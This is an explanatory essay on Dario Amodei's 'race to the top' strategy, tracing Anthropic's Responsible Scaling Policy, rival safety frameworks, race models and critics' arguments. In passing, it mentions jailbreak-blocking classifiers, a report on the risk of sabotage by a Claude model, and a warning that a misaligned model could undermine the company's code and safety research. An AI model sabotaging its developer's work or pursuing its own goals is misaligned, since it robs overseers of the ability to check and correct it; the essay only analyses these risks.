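# Dario Amodei's "race to the top" and the case for a safety-focused AI company

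## Why Amodei thinks a safety-focused company must build leading AI models

Dario Amodei is the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models. He has warned for years that AI could do catastrophic harm, and his company builds some of the most capable AI. He reconciles the two with a strategy he calls the "race to the top". He argues that a company worried about the dangers should train frontier models (models among the most capable of their time) and show that good safety practices are compatible with doing so. This would push other frontier companies, such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind, to match those practices. The opposite is a race to the bottom, in which each company cuts safety work for fear that rivals will gain by cutting theirs.

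Amodei earned a physics doctorate at Princeton, moved into machine learning and joined OpenAI in 2016. He became its vice president of research and helped build GPT-2 and GPT-3, the language models that preceded ChatGPT. Perrigo reported in *Inside Anthropic*, a 2024 profile for TIME, that Amodei and six senior colleagues resigned in late 2020 and founded Anthropic early in 2021. Seven more OpenAI staff soon followed.

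In a 2023 interview, Fortune's *Anthropic's CEO says why he quit his job at OpenAI*, Amodei said his group held two beliefs more strongly than most of their colleagues did. One was that models would keep improving as developers put more computing power into them. The other was that scale alone would not give a model good values, so safety needed work of its own. At the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* in early 2025, he recalled that OpenAI's leaders broadly accepted the first belief, but his group did not think they took the second seriously. Perrigo's reporting includes a more personal account from someone who spoke with Amodei at the time and said he distrusted OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman.

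Amodei denies that he left OpenAI over its deal with Microsoft or over selling AI as such. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Dario Amodei*, from November 2024, he concludes that arguing with a boss's vision is unproductive, and that someone who thinks they have a better way should leave and build a company around it. If staff and customers like the result, he said, "people will copy it".

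### The premises

The argument starts from the claim that several actors will build powerful AI whatever Anthropic does. Amodei told Perrigo that the ingredients are simple and that anyone with enough money can combine them. In a July 2025 interview with the journalist Alex Kantrowitz, which The Singju Post transcribed, he added that slowing down one company would not stop other companies or rival states. The claim is hard to dispute in 2026, but it was less obvious in 2020, and Amodei's own history of the field is in tension with it. He told Fridman that a single-digit number of people had driven the whole field forward by seeing what scale could do. If so few people mattered that much, the field might have advanced more slowly had they stayed out.

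In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, his fullest statement of the strategy, Amodei (2026) also argues that the danger of AI depends on how developers build it, rather than being fixed like the odds of a dice throw. Whether a criminal can use a model to make a biological weapon depends on the developer's safeguards and tests. Whether people lose control of a model depends on how carefully the developer trains it, how well researchers can see inside it, and whether the company will hold it back when something looks wrong. In the Fortune interview, he had put the chance that things go wrong at perhaps 10 or 20 percent, and in his view developers can change that chance.

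Then there is the claim about research, which Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) sets out at length. It gives four reasons for doing safety work on frontier models:

- The most serious problems may only appear in systems near human level.
- Some safety methods only work on large models.
- Researchers need to know how safety properties change as models grow.
- If large models do turn out to be very dangerous, only work on large models is likely to prove it.

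Renting access to somebody else's model is not enough, Anthropic added, because researchers need to retrain the system and examine its insides.

Amodei's example comes from OpenAI, where he and others developed reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. He told Kantrowitz that it did not work on GPT-1 because the model was too small, and that his team scaled up GPT-2 and GPT-3 to study such methods. But the same work gave OpenAI a commercial product and showed everyone else what scale could do. *Core views* acknowledges that safety research requiring large models may speed up the arrival of dangerous ones, which it calls a difficult trade-off.

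None of this yet requires a commercial company, since a non-profit could train large models and study them without releasing them. In *Building Anthropic*, a recorded conversation that Anthropic published, one of its founders recalled doubting that more AI labs were good for the world and arguing for a long time for something similar, a non-profit devoted to safety research. He said he gave way for pragmatic reasons. Another founder pointed to the need for capital, and training did become expensive. Amodei told Perrigo in 2024 that Claude 3 had cost between $30 million and $300 million to train, and that frontier models of that year would cost about $1 billion.

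The remaining premise, that a company at the frontier can change how the others behave, turns a research programme into the race to the top. *Core views* offers little argument for this premise, and the researcher Andy Matuschak found the essay unpersuasive for that reason in *Anthropic*, his notes on it. He wrote that founders, funders and employees would all face strong incentives to accelerate, and that Anthropic had not explained why other labs would pay attention to its published safety work. Amodei answered later and in pieces, mostly in interviews.

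### How one company is supposed to move the others

Publishing research is the simplest way to influence other companies. From its early days, Anthropic funded a team under co-founder Chris Olah to work on interpretability, the study of what goes on inside an AI model. The work had no commercial use for three or four years, but Anthropic published it anyway. Amodei told Fridman that other companies then took it up, some because it inspired them and some because they did not want to look less responsible. He gives constitutional AI as another example. In this method, a developer writes down a set of principles, and a copy of the model judges the model's answers against them during training. OpenAI later published a "model spec", a document on how its models should behave, which Amodei also counted as an instance of the race to the top.

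A public example also helps people inside rival companies who already want their company to do the same, because they can tell their managers that Anthropic is doing it. Amodei says this happened with the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic's voluntary policy on catastrophic risk.

Recruitment is the channel of influence Amodei describes most vividly. AI companies compete hard for a small pool of researchers, and he says many candidates chose Anthropic because of a particular practice. He asks each of them to tell the companies they turned down that they came "because of X". Once a few have done so, he says, those companies become much more interested in X, "almost without fail". In his 2024 version of the story, X was interpretability, and other companies soon formed interpretability teams. By November 2026 he was presenting the pattern as a general rule drawn from thousands of candidates.

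The mechanism is believable, since losing a researcher hurts a company and a stated reason is hard to ignore. The evidence that it has a strong effect is weaker, because it comes from Amodei himself and he names no company that changed course after hearing such a reason. Interpretability is also an imperfect example, because he lists it among the things his group worked on at OpenAI before leaving to found Anthropic.

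Customers are meant to create similar pressure. Kahn (2025) reported in *Anthropic is all in on ‘AI safety’* that Salesforce's clients, especially in finance and health care, pressed it to work more closely with Anthropic because they thought Claude was more secure than its competitors. Kahn also found that Claude was winning business largely because it did better at work that companies pay for, above all coding. To a bank, safety means that the model follows instructions, invents few facts and does not leak secrets, which only partly overlaps with preventing a catastrophe. Customers will probably reward that kind of safety much more reliably than efforts to prevent catastrophes.

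Amodei mentions the media only in passing, as another audience to which companies would rather look responsible. He gives more weight to regulation. The founders compared a good safety practice to the seat belt, which one carmaker can introduce and the rest can copy, and they named the regulatory environment as one of the forces that would lead the rest of the industry to follow. Amodei adds that detailed public analyses of risk help society oversee the companies. Perrigo reported that he also hoped voluntary commitments would eventually inspire binding rules. Andrew Strait of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a think tank, was sceptical, telling Perrigo that without those rules, voluntary processes could easily give way to the profit motive.

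Amodei wrote in 2026 that the race to the top does not mean rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI, though people often read it that way. When Kantrowitz asked him about a claim by Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, that Amodei thinks only he can build AI safely, Amodei called it an "outrageous lie". He said it does not matter who wins a race to the top, because everyone has adopted the good practices, just as everyone loses a race to the bottom whoever wins.

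It does matter who leads along the way, however, and Amodei admits "a real tension" here. A leading company can do more to raise other companies' standards, but being ahead also accelerates the field. He says the strategy still works to some extent from behind, but less powerfully. He grants that Anthropic has made many mistakes in handling the tension, but he thinks its record vindicates the approach overall. The same tension underlies a later dispute over whether Anthropic had promised not to push the frontier.

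### A worked example

A hypothetical example shows when the race to the top should work. Suppose a safety practice slows a company's model development by 2 units. The practice also attracts recruits and customers to the company. Better staff and more revenue speed up development, so their benefit can be measured in the same units.

If the reward is 3 and the practice slows a company by 2, the first company to adopt it comes out 1 ahead. Its rivals lose staff and sales, so they copy the practice. Once every company has adopted it, none draws recruits away from the others, so the reward disappears and each company is 2 units slower than at the start. But no company gains by dropping the practice alone, since it would regain 2 and lose 3. This seems to be what Amodei means by moving the industry to a better equilibrium. It also fits his remark that copying wipes out Anthropic's advantage and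 forces it to find a new one.

If the reward is only 1, the company that adopts the practice ends up 1 behind. Its rivals don't copy it, and the company bears the loss for as long as it continues the practice.

A practice spreads when companies gain more from it than they lose. Publishing interpretability research or a list of principles should spread, because it is fairly inexpensive and outsiders can easily see it. An extra round of internal checks may not spread even if it is inexpensive, because outsiders can't see it and so don't know to reward it.

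But suppose a company would lose 40 by no longer training new models. Any reward for stopping would have to come from researchers and customers, and it would probably shrink as the company fell behind, because many of them came for the strongest models. Even with a generous reward of 5, the company would be down 35. A law could change these incentives by adding penalties. Any penalty above 1 would be enough to make companies adopt the practice that earned a reward of 1. To make them stop training, the penalty would have to exceed 35, or a rule would have to stop every company at once so that none fell behind the others.

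Amodei described the problem to Perrigo as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by betraying the other, but both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. He wants to change the incentives so that the dilemma disappears. On these numbers, recruits and customers can shift the incentives enough to get companies to adopt easy, visible practices, but not enough to get them to halt development.

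### The first test: holding back Claude

Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022, when it had roughly 50 employees. By Perrigo's account, the staff had never seen anything so powerful. That summer, Amodei made the expensive decision to keep the model for internal safety testing because he feared that releasing it would set off a race. OpenAI launched ChatGPT on November 30. Anthropic released Claude in March 2023, explaining in *Core views* that the gap between Claude and the public state of the art had narrowed.

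Perrigo wrote that the decision likely cost Anthropic billions of dollars. Amodei has since said in a podcast interview, reported by NDTV, that Anthropic probably gave up the lead in consumer AI, but that in return "probably the world gained a few months". He had been less sure when he spoke to Perrigo, saying the decision was probably right but "not totally clear-cut".

Anthropic's project had an awkward effect on rivals. According to a report carried by Inside Retail, which drew on people familiar with the matter, OpenAI officials had considered launching a chat assistant alongside GPT-4 in March 2023. Then, in mid-November 2022, rumours of Anthropic's project reached Altman, who told his staff to get a chatbot ready as fast as they could. One of the report's sources remembered suddenly having two weeks to ship it. Similarly, according to an earlier news story that the programmer Simon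 Willison summarised in *How ChatGPT Kicked Off an A.I. Arms Race*, OpenAI released ChatGPT mainly so that other companies would not upstage it.

Anthropic's restraint, then, did not lead OpenAI to hold back. The worked example would predict this, since holding back a finished product is costly and few outsiders could see Anthropic doing it. The decision helped Anthropic's reputation later, when many people in AI safety took it as a sign that the company meant what it said, but the race had already started by then.

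Amodei's "few months" may still be right, depending on the comparison. The race would probably have begun about three months sooner if Anthropic had released Claude in the summer of 2022. If Anthropic had never built Claude, OpenAI might have waited until March 2023, which would have delayed the race by more than three months. The second estimate is shaky because it rests on anonymous recollections of a date that OpenAI had only considered, and another competitor might have alarmed Altman instead. But the comparison with a world without Claude fits the standard Amodei set for Anthropic in 2026, which was to make the overall risk from AI lower than it would be if the company did not exist.

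## The Responsible Scaling Policy as a model for other companies, 2023 to 2026

Anthropic had tried to set an example by holding back the first Claude, but few outsiders could see it do so. Its next attempt was the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), which it published on September 19, 2023, when no other AI company had a similar policy.

The policy rested on if-then commitments, which are promises to have specific safeguards in place if a model shows a specific dangerous ability. Anthropic sorted the safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely modelled on the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. ASL-1 was for harmless systems such as a chess program, and ASL-2 was for the chatbots of 2023. ASL-3 was for models that could substantially raise the risk of a catastrophe, and required much stronger protection against misuse and theft. The higher levels stayed largely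 undefined. Anthropic (2026) later explained that it was hard to specify safeguards for models several generations away.

Anthropic would test a model for a dangerous ability, compare the result with a threshold, and apply the safeguards of the matching level before going further. If those safeguards were not ready, it would pause the training of more powerful models until they were. It planned to test at least every three months, and whenever a model's effective compute (computing power adjusted for better training methods) had grown fourfold. It aimed to have the tests trigger early, when a model had one-sixth of the effective compute at which it would become dangerous. A model just below that point could then grow fourfold before the next test and still have only about two-thirds of the dangerous amount.

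In October 2024, Anthropic reported that it had not designed its tests in one domain to establish the sixfold buffer, and that its methods could not predict such buffers with confidence. It had also finished one round of tests three days late and left basic prompting techniques out of others. It judged that these lapses posed minimal risk. Version 2.0 of the policy, which took effect the same day as the report, replaced the sixfold figure with a general requirement and extended the three-month interval to six months.

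### Biological weapons and the move to ASL-3

Version 2.0's weapons threshold was the ability to significantly help people with a basic science background obtain, produce or deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. According to the policy's appendix, quoted in *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, Anthropic would compare what attackers could achieve with full access to the model to what they could achieve with the online resources of 2023. The imagined attackers have money and up to a year, but no specialist training.

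Anthropic found the risk of biological weapons harder to test for than to define. Claude models eventually passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so Anthropic could no longer use those tests to argue that the risk was low. But passing them did not show that the risk was high, since knowing biology is different from being able to make a weapon. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, and such studies take so long that stronger models are available by the time they finish.

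When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 on May 22, 2025, it applied the ASL-3 safeguards as a precaution. It could not say that the model had crossed the threshold that required them, but it could no longer rule that out. Anthropic's safety report for the model describes a trial in which people drafted plans for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with the model's help scored about two and a half times as high as those with only the internet.

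Anthropic had planned four layers of protection against misuse. It would vet anyone who needed looser safeguards, such as safety testers. AI models called classifiers would screen requests and answers as they appeared and block dangerous ones. Slower monitoring would look for whatever the classifiers missed, and staff would respond quickly when someone found a jailbreak, a way of tricking a model past its safeguards. The company also planned to require several people to approve access to the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, to make them harder to steal.

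Anthropic had these safeguards ready, so it did not have to pause. It had also been changing the policy's requirements. On March 31, 2025, version 2.1 dropped a promise to define the tests for each level before building models that reached the level below. On May 14, eight days before the release, version 2.2 narrowed the ASL-3 security standard to exclude theft by sophisticated insiders. Anthropic reasoned that the danger at this level came from large numbers of people getting around the classifiers, and that few employees could steal a model anyway. That is plausible, but an outsider could not tell whether Anthropic was correcting a mistake or weakening a standard it would soon have to meet.

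### What Amodei told governments

Amodei presented the policy at the UK's AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on November 1, 2023. In his prepared remarks, which Anthropic published, he credited the idea to the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit whose evaluation team later became METR. He explained that nobody can predict when a model will gain a particular dangerous skill, so companies need frequent tests and a plan for bad results. If a model showed such a skill, Anthropic would not deploy it or train more powerful models until safeguards were in place.

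Amodei called policies like the Responsible Scaling Policy a prototype for regulation, not a substitute for it. He did not want governments to write Anthropic's version into law, because it was a first attempt and almost certainly flawed. He hoped that other companies would improve on it and that governments would turn the best parts of each policy into testing and auditing rules with real oversight. He wanted this to be a race to the top among countries as well as companies.

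### Who followed, and why

OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework on December 18, 2023. Like Anthropic, OpenAI would test its models for dangerous abilities, grade the results and hold a model back if too much risk remained after safeguards. It would release a model only if the remaining risk was "medium" or lower. OpenAI planned to test more often than Anthropic, at every doubling of effective compute, but its rule on development was looser than Anthropic's, since work on a model could continue as long as the remaining risk was "high" or lower.

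Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework followed on May 17, 2024, with its own thresholds for biology, cyberattacks, autonomy and AI research. DeepMind did not specify in advance which safeguards each threshold would require, and it aimed to have the framework working only by early 2025. Anthropic has written that both rivals adopted similar frameworks "within a few months", although DeepMind's came eight months after Anthropic's policy.

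Both companies measured in effective compute, as Anthropic did, which suggests that they drew on its policy or on the same advice. Shared advice is plausible because the Alignment Research Center's evaluators had helped Anthropic with the RSP and, a week after it appeared, published their own case for every developer to adopt such a policy. Governments were also pushing companies to publish safety policies. Britain asked leading companies to do so before the Bletchley summit, and OpenAI announced its preparedness team days before that meeting. DeepMind published its framework four days before the next summit, in Seoul.

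The best evidence for Anthropic's influence is that it went first, with a complete policy in force before the British government published its list of recommended practices. Rivals could no longer say that a frontier company could not operate under such a policy. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, often a harsh critic of Anthropic, grants in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company got OpenAI and DeepMind to develop frameworks. These policies probably came sooner and were more detailed because of Anthropic, but evaluators and governments might well have obtained something similar without it.

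In Seoul on May 21, 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which the British and South Korean governments had organised. The signatories agreed to set thresholds for intolerable risk and, in the extreme, not to develop or deploy a model if they could not stay below them. The commitments had the RSP's if-then structure, including the pause, but were weaker because each company chose its own thresholds and nobody could enforce the promise. Governments deserve most of the credit for this stage, since they set a February 2025 deadline for publishing policies, and Meta, Microsoft and Amazon all published theirs around then. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis published by the research organisation GovAI, counted 11 companies that had followed Anthropic by early 2026.

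California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on September 29, 2025, made part of the idea compulsory. Large frontier companies must publish a framework describing their thresholds and safeguards for catastrophic risk, and must follow it or face fines of up to $1 million per violation. The law does not require a pause or set any thresholds itself, and a company can change its framework if it publishes its reasons.

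Anthropic endorsed the bill before it passed. In an October 2026 post, which Mowshowitz reprinted in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Amodei wrote that the company had played "a key role" and had argued for a stronger version. But State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, had been working on the subject since at least 2024, when Newsom vetoed his earlier, stricter bill. Newsom then convened an expert group, which recommended more transparency. Anthropic's clearest contribution was an existing industry practice that lawmakers could require. Anthropic complies with the law through a separate document, its Frontier Compliance Framework, so the RSP remains voluntary.

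An exception for competition also appeared in one policy after another. In a footnote to the 2023 RSP, Anthropic allowed itself to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless actor about to cause a global catastrophe. Williams and Freund trace how version 2.0 widened this exception in October 2024, letting the company lower its safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protection. DeepMind wrote in February 2025 that its adoption of safeguards might depend on whether others adopted similar ones, and OpenAI added a clause about less careful competitors that April. By the spring of 2025, all three companies had made their promises depend partly on one another's behaviour, though they may have done so independently, since they faced the same rivals.

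### Version 3.0

On February 24, 2026, Anthropic replaced the RSP with version 3.0, a complete rewrite. Anthropic had previously described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. It removed that language, and with it its apparent unilateral commitment to pause regardless of what its rivals did.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now sets narrower conditions for delay in an appendix on competitors. The appendix defines a "highly capable" model as one that could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one.

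- If Anthropic has such a model or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay development and release until it can argue strongly that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. This duty ends if Anthropic stops believing that it has a significant lead.
- If Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor at this level has contained the risk, it will match their protection, and will delay until it does.
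- If a competitor adopts a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay anything.

These conditions leave out what may be the most likely situation, a close race in which at least one company is careless. Anthropic no longer has the duty that comes with a lead if even one rival is close, or the duty to match the others if even one is careless.

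Anthropic also separated what it will do itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For models that could help people with basic training make known kinds of biological weapon, it promises to keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3. For models that could help expert teams make weapons far deadlier than COVID-19, it promises to extend ASL-3-strength protections to more uses of the model and to advise policymakers. Its advice to the industry is more demanding and would probably require security strong enough to stop state-backed hackers from stealing the model. Anthropic hopes to reach that standard but does not promise to do so alone. Mowshowitz pointed out that if the recommendations describe what safety requires, a company doing less is presumably not doing enough.

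In place of the old promises, Anthropic offered more openness. It now publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a set of nonbinding goals on which it grades itself. Some goals are modest, such as launching ambitious security research projects, which it had done by April. Others require a particular result, such as building an automated system that finds at least as many jailbreaks as all the participants in its bug bounty, a programme that rewards people for finding flaws, could find together. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that the company finished this system in October, almost three months early.

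Anthropic must also publish a risk report every three to six months. It covers the company's public models and any internal ones that pose significant extra risk, and explains why Anthropic thinks the benefits justify going ahead. If that case depends heavily on rivals posing similar risks anyway, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the board, must approve the report. SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026) reports that in August 2026 Anthropic disclosed two unreleased models stronger than Claude Mythos 5. Outsiders would otherwise have known little about these models, which the company was already using heavily. Anthropic also raised one of its risk ratings from "very low" to "low" after security incidents involving its models.

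Outside review is much more limited. Version 3.0 requires it only when a report covers a highly capable model and Anthropic has removed so much from the public version that readers cannot judge its conclusions. Until then, Williams and Freund wrote, Anthropic "will effectively be grading its own homework". When review is required, the reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic and must be free to publish criticism.

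Anthropic made four smaller revisions by July. Version 3.1, on April 2, stated that Anthropic could still pause whenever it thought best. It also clarified that the threshold for AI research meant doubling the rate of AI progress, not the productivity of researchers. In a footnote's example, computing power and algorithms each improve threefold in a normal year, so effective compute grows ninefold, and two years of progress in one year would mean 81-fold growth. Version 3.2 gave the trust power to request outside reviews and approve the reviewers, and version 3.3 revised the threshold for the deadlier biological weapons.

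Version 3.4, on July 8, changed the research threshold again, making it harder to reach. Anthropic decided that a model would not cross it just by making progress much faster than it would be without AI, if the overall pace was steady or slowing. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that on November 10 Anthropic said it had met the threshold, based on its rate of progress and what it expected from future models rather than on what it had seen in current ones.

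### Was the promise ever binding?

Anthropic's main reason for version 3.0 was a collective action problem. If a careful company stops while others continue, the least careful ones set the pace, and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not yet happened but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

Anthropic had also expected thresholds to produce agreement about danger, but the biology results were ambiguous and gave it a weak case to put to other companies and governments. Federal action had been slow. Although the ASL-3 safeguards had been practical to implement, some of those for later levels might be impossible for one company to implement alone. Anthropic cited the research organisation RAND, which had concluded that its highest standard for protecting model weights was "currently not possible".

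Williams and Freund add that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so would bring heavy burdens or a pause. One decision shows the difficulty. On February 10, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but said that this was becoming harder to rule out with confidence. Crossing it would have obliged the company to show how it had dealt with the risk of a model pursuing its own goals. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of the policy removed that threshold. Anthropic did not simply avoid the work, however, because it had already published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6.

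Many critics objected less to the new policy than to how Anthropic had described the old one. In October 2023 Evan Hubinger, a researcher at the company, published the essay *RSPs are pauses done right*. Amodei described the policy just as firmly at Bletchley Park. In *responsible scaling policy v3*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, one commenter argued that a company has not committed to pausing if it can change the commitment at any time. On this view, staff should have told people in 2023 that they were misreading the policy.

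Anthropic can answer that it always reserved the right to revise the RSP and that it published the exception for competitors in a footnote, but a footnote does little to correct a firm public promise. Williams and Freund, who came to support the rewrite on balance, agree that Anthropic gave the impression of a binding promise and failed to correct it. The promise's removal troubled them less than it did others, partly because they had never thought a pause likely. But they worry that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies without becoming more open in return.

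Amodei defended the change on October 21, 2026, in a reply to Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI, who had included it in a longer list of criticisms (Constantin, 2026, *I take responsibility*). According to Mowshowitz's summary, Amodei said that flexibility required both the new RSP and the separate compliance framework.

The need for flexibility is a good reason to rewrite thresholds that fit the evidence badly, but a weaker reason to drop the promise to stop, since Anthropic could have revised the thresholds and kept the promise. Only the fear of falling behind explains that choice. That fear also casts doubt on the most ambitious part of the race to the top, the idea that one company can accept limits that put it at a serious disadvantage and bring its rivals along. As the payoff example predicts, after two and a half years rivals had copied the tests, the published frameworks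 and some of the classifiers, but Anthropic did not trust them to match a pause.

The case for spreading less demanding practices still holds, and version 3.0 adds new ones that rivals can copy, the roadmap and the risk reports. Anthropic can also still choose to hold back. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that on November 30, 2026, the company paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security work could keep up. But rivals and governments could not have counted on that decision in advance, as the 2023 policy had seemed to allow.

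## The charge that Anthropic speeds up the race, 2024 to 2026

Some of Anthropic's early supporters believed that, before the RSP existed, Amodei had also promised that Anthropic would not push forward the frontier of AI capability. If he did, the company broke that promise in 2024.

### The disputed promise and Claude 3

Anthropic's published statements were cautious but allowed it to release frontier models. In *Core views*, from March 2023, it wrote that it generally did not publish its research on improving capabilities because it did not want to speed up progress. It said it would be thoughtful about demonstrating frontier capabilities and would make every effort to keep safety research from hastening the deployment of dangerous technology. But *Core views* also argued for working at the frontier, and it did not promise that Anthropic would hold back its best models. The RSP let Anthropic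 release the strongest model in the world if it had the right safeguards.

Some people remember hearing more than this in private. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and an early investor in Anthropic, came away believing that the company had a policy of not advancing the frontier. The writer Gwern Branwen recalled getting the impression, from a conversation with Amodei in late October 2022, that Anthropic would train models at or beyond the frontier for safety research, but would release only second-best ones and wait for a competitor to go first. Nishad Singh, a former executive of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and another early investor, reportedly had the same understanding. These are recollections, Singh's secondhand, and nobody has produced a written commitment. A member of the forum LessWrong later remembered several Anthropic employees saying that not advancing the frontier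 had never been an explicit commitment, though it might have described the company's priorities for a while.

On March 4, 2024, Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus and said it beat competing models, including GPT-4, on most of the usual tests. Defenders of the release reply that GPT-4 was almost a year old. Anthropic acknowledged in a footnote that others had reported higher scores for a newer version of GPT-4. OpenAI had almost certainly progressed beyond GPT-4 by then, so it probably learned little from Claude 3 about what was possible.

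That is a good answer to the charge that Claude 3 sped up the race, but a weaker one to the charge that Amodei broke his word, because under the policy Branwen remembered, Anthropic would have waited for a rival to release something better first. The answer also covers only Claude 3. Anthropic claimed the lead again with Claude 3.5 Sonnet that June, and did so routinely after that.

Amodei probably did describe a policy like this, since several people understood him in much the same way. He may have meant it as a plan while they took it as a promise. Either way, Anthropic does not seem to have told them when the plan changed, which is a serious lapse for a company that was asking them for money or labour.

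### One more strong competitor

The critics argue chiefly that another strong company makes everyone hurry. In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, a response to Amodei's essay of that name, Mowshowitz reads Amodei as affirming a commitment to race because others will go ahead regardless. Mowshowitz broadly sides with fellow critics Oliver Habryka and Daniel Kokotajlo.

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled this worry mathematically in *Racing to the precipice* (2013). In their model, each team has a level of capability and chooses how careful to be, on a scale from 0 to 1. Its score is its capability minus its care, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. The winner's level of care is the probability that this AI does not cause a disaster. If it does, every team gets 0. If it doesn't, the winner gets 1 and every other team gets 1 − *e*, where *e*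 is the teams' "enmity", or how much they mind losing to each other.

Suppose the teams know one another's capabilities, and the leader is ahead of the runner-up by *d*. If the leader chooses care *s*, the runner-up can overtake it only by choosing care below *s* − *d*, so its expected payoff from winning is at most *s* − *d*. Its expected payoff from losing is *s*(1 − *e*). The runner-up gains nothing by overtaking if *s*(1 − *e*) is at least *s* − *d*, which is true when *s* is at most *d*/*e*. The leader can therefore choose care as high as *d*/*e*, up to a maximum of 1, without giving a rival reason to take less care and overtake it.

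Suppose two teams have capabilities of 0.9 and 0.5, and enmity is 0.8. The lead is 0.4, so the leader can set its level of care at 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50%. If a third team joins with a capability of 0.8, the lead shrinks to 0.1, care falls to 0.125 and the chance of disaster rises to 87.5%. But if the third team had a capability of 1.7, it would lead by 0.8 and could be completely careful. Anthropic relies on similar reasoning in version 3.0 of the RSP, where it promises to delay a dangerous model if it has a significant lead.

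This model deals with how dangerous a race is, not with when powerful AI arrives. It supports the claim that a close race leaves less room for caution, but the claim that Anthropic makes powerful AI arrive sooner needs other evidence, such as the report that rumours of Claude hurried OpenAI into launching ChatGPT.

Amodei rejects the model's assumption that being careful always makes a team less competitive, because he expects recruits and customers to favor careful companies. But he seems to accept the assumption for the safeguards that would hurt competitiveness most, since fear of falling behind led Anthropic to drop its promise to pause.

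He also thinks others would have built powerful AI anyway. If some other company would have reached 0.8 without Anthropic, then Anthropic's arrival changes little. That is quite plausible today, with so many well-funded developers. But if Anthropic's founders had stayed at OpenAI in 2021, that company might have had a longer lead and more room to be careful. The main disagreement is over whether OpenAI's leaders would have used that room, and the founders left partly because they doubted it.

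Armstrong and colleagues also found that the danger tends to rise as teams learn more about one another's capabilities, because a team that knows the race is close has more reason to take risks. This is awkward for Anthropic because when it disclosed its two stronger unreleased models in August 2026, it informed the public but also showed competitors how far they had to go. Publishing safety methods does not give competitors that information.

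### Money and computing power

Another argument concerns what a company must do to stay at the frontier. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can drive a race to the bottom, but points out that Amodei's own company is winning the race. In *Two Anthropics*, Dubach argues that the idea of raising rivals' standards increasingly conflicts with what Anthropic has become. Anthropic raised $124 million in its first large funding round in May 2021, and by February 2026 investors valued it at $380 billion.

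The best evidence for the argument is Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which the company filed on October 26 to sell shares to the public. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, put the company's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion. Its revenue in the third quarter was $16.8 billion, 45% more than in the quarter before. At that level of revenue, the commitments equal about 12 years of revenue. Anthropic can only afford them if it keeps growing very fast or raises much more money.

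Growth, in turn, depends on stronger models. Mowshowitz concluded that the core of the business plan was "closing the loop", or recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build more capable ones, which then do the same. By his reading, Anthropic told investors that it would lose to its rivals if it did not achieve this. Downing (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, reported that Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on computing in the first half of 2026, with less than a third going to serving customers and most of the rest to research and development. Research and development can include safety research, so the figure does not show how much Anthropic spent on making models more capable.

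In the same document, Anthropic warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon* (Nolan, 2026) also quoted a warning that a misaligned model could undermine the company's code and research, because Claude writes much of the code and does a growing share of the research, including safety research. Anthropic was telling investors that the way it planned to grow could also weaken its ability to check whether its models were safe.

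Anthropic's investors cannot simply order Amodei to move faster. Mowshowitz noted that a special class of shares lets the founders largely run the company for as long as they stay, and that the company had $131 billion on hand. But Anthropic still has to pay for chips, and Amodei has acknowledged that investors can have influence without formal control. In a 2025 message to staff about seeking investment from the Gulf states, he wrote that the prospect of future funding could give investors "some soft power".

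This evidence shows that slowing down for long would be very expensive. It doesn't prove that money decided any particular safety question, and Anthropic did pause the general release of new advanced models a month after the filing. Mowshowitz found little sign in the filing that Anthropic would slow its development alone.

### A careful reputation

Some critics in effective altruism, a movement from which Anthropic drew early staff and funders, make a different complaint. They say that people who fear AI join Anthropic because they think it is the responsible company, and that many of them then help build stronger models. The critics want these employees to stop working on capabilities or press for stronger governance.

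How much this adds to the race depends on what those employees would have done otherwise. A researcher who would otherwise have joined OpenAI adds little to the industry's total effort, while one who would have refused to work on capabilities anywhere else adds a lot. Worried employees may also restrain the company from inside, though outsiders can seldom see this.

The problem is hard to avoid, because the recruits and customers a company gains by being careful also help it develop AI faster. If they didn't, the company would put little pressure on its rivals.

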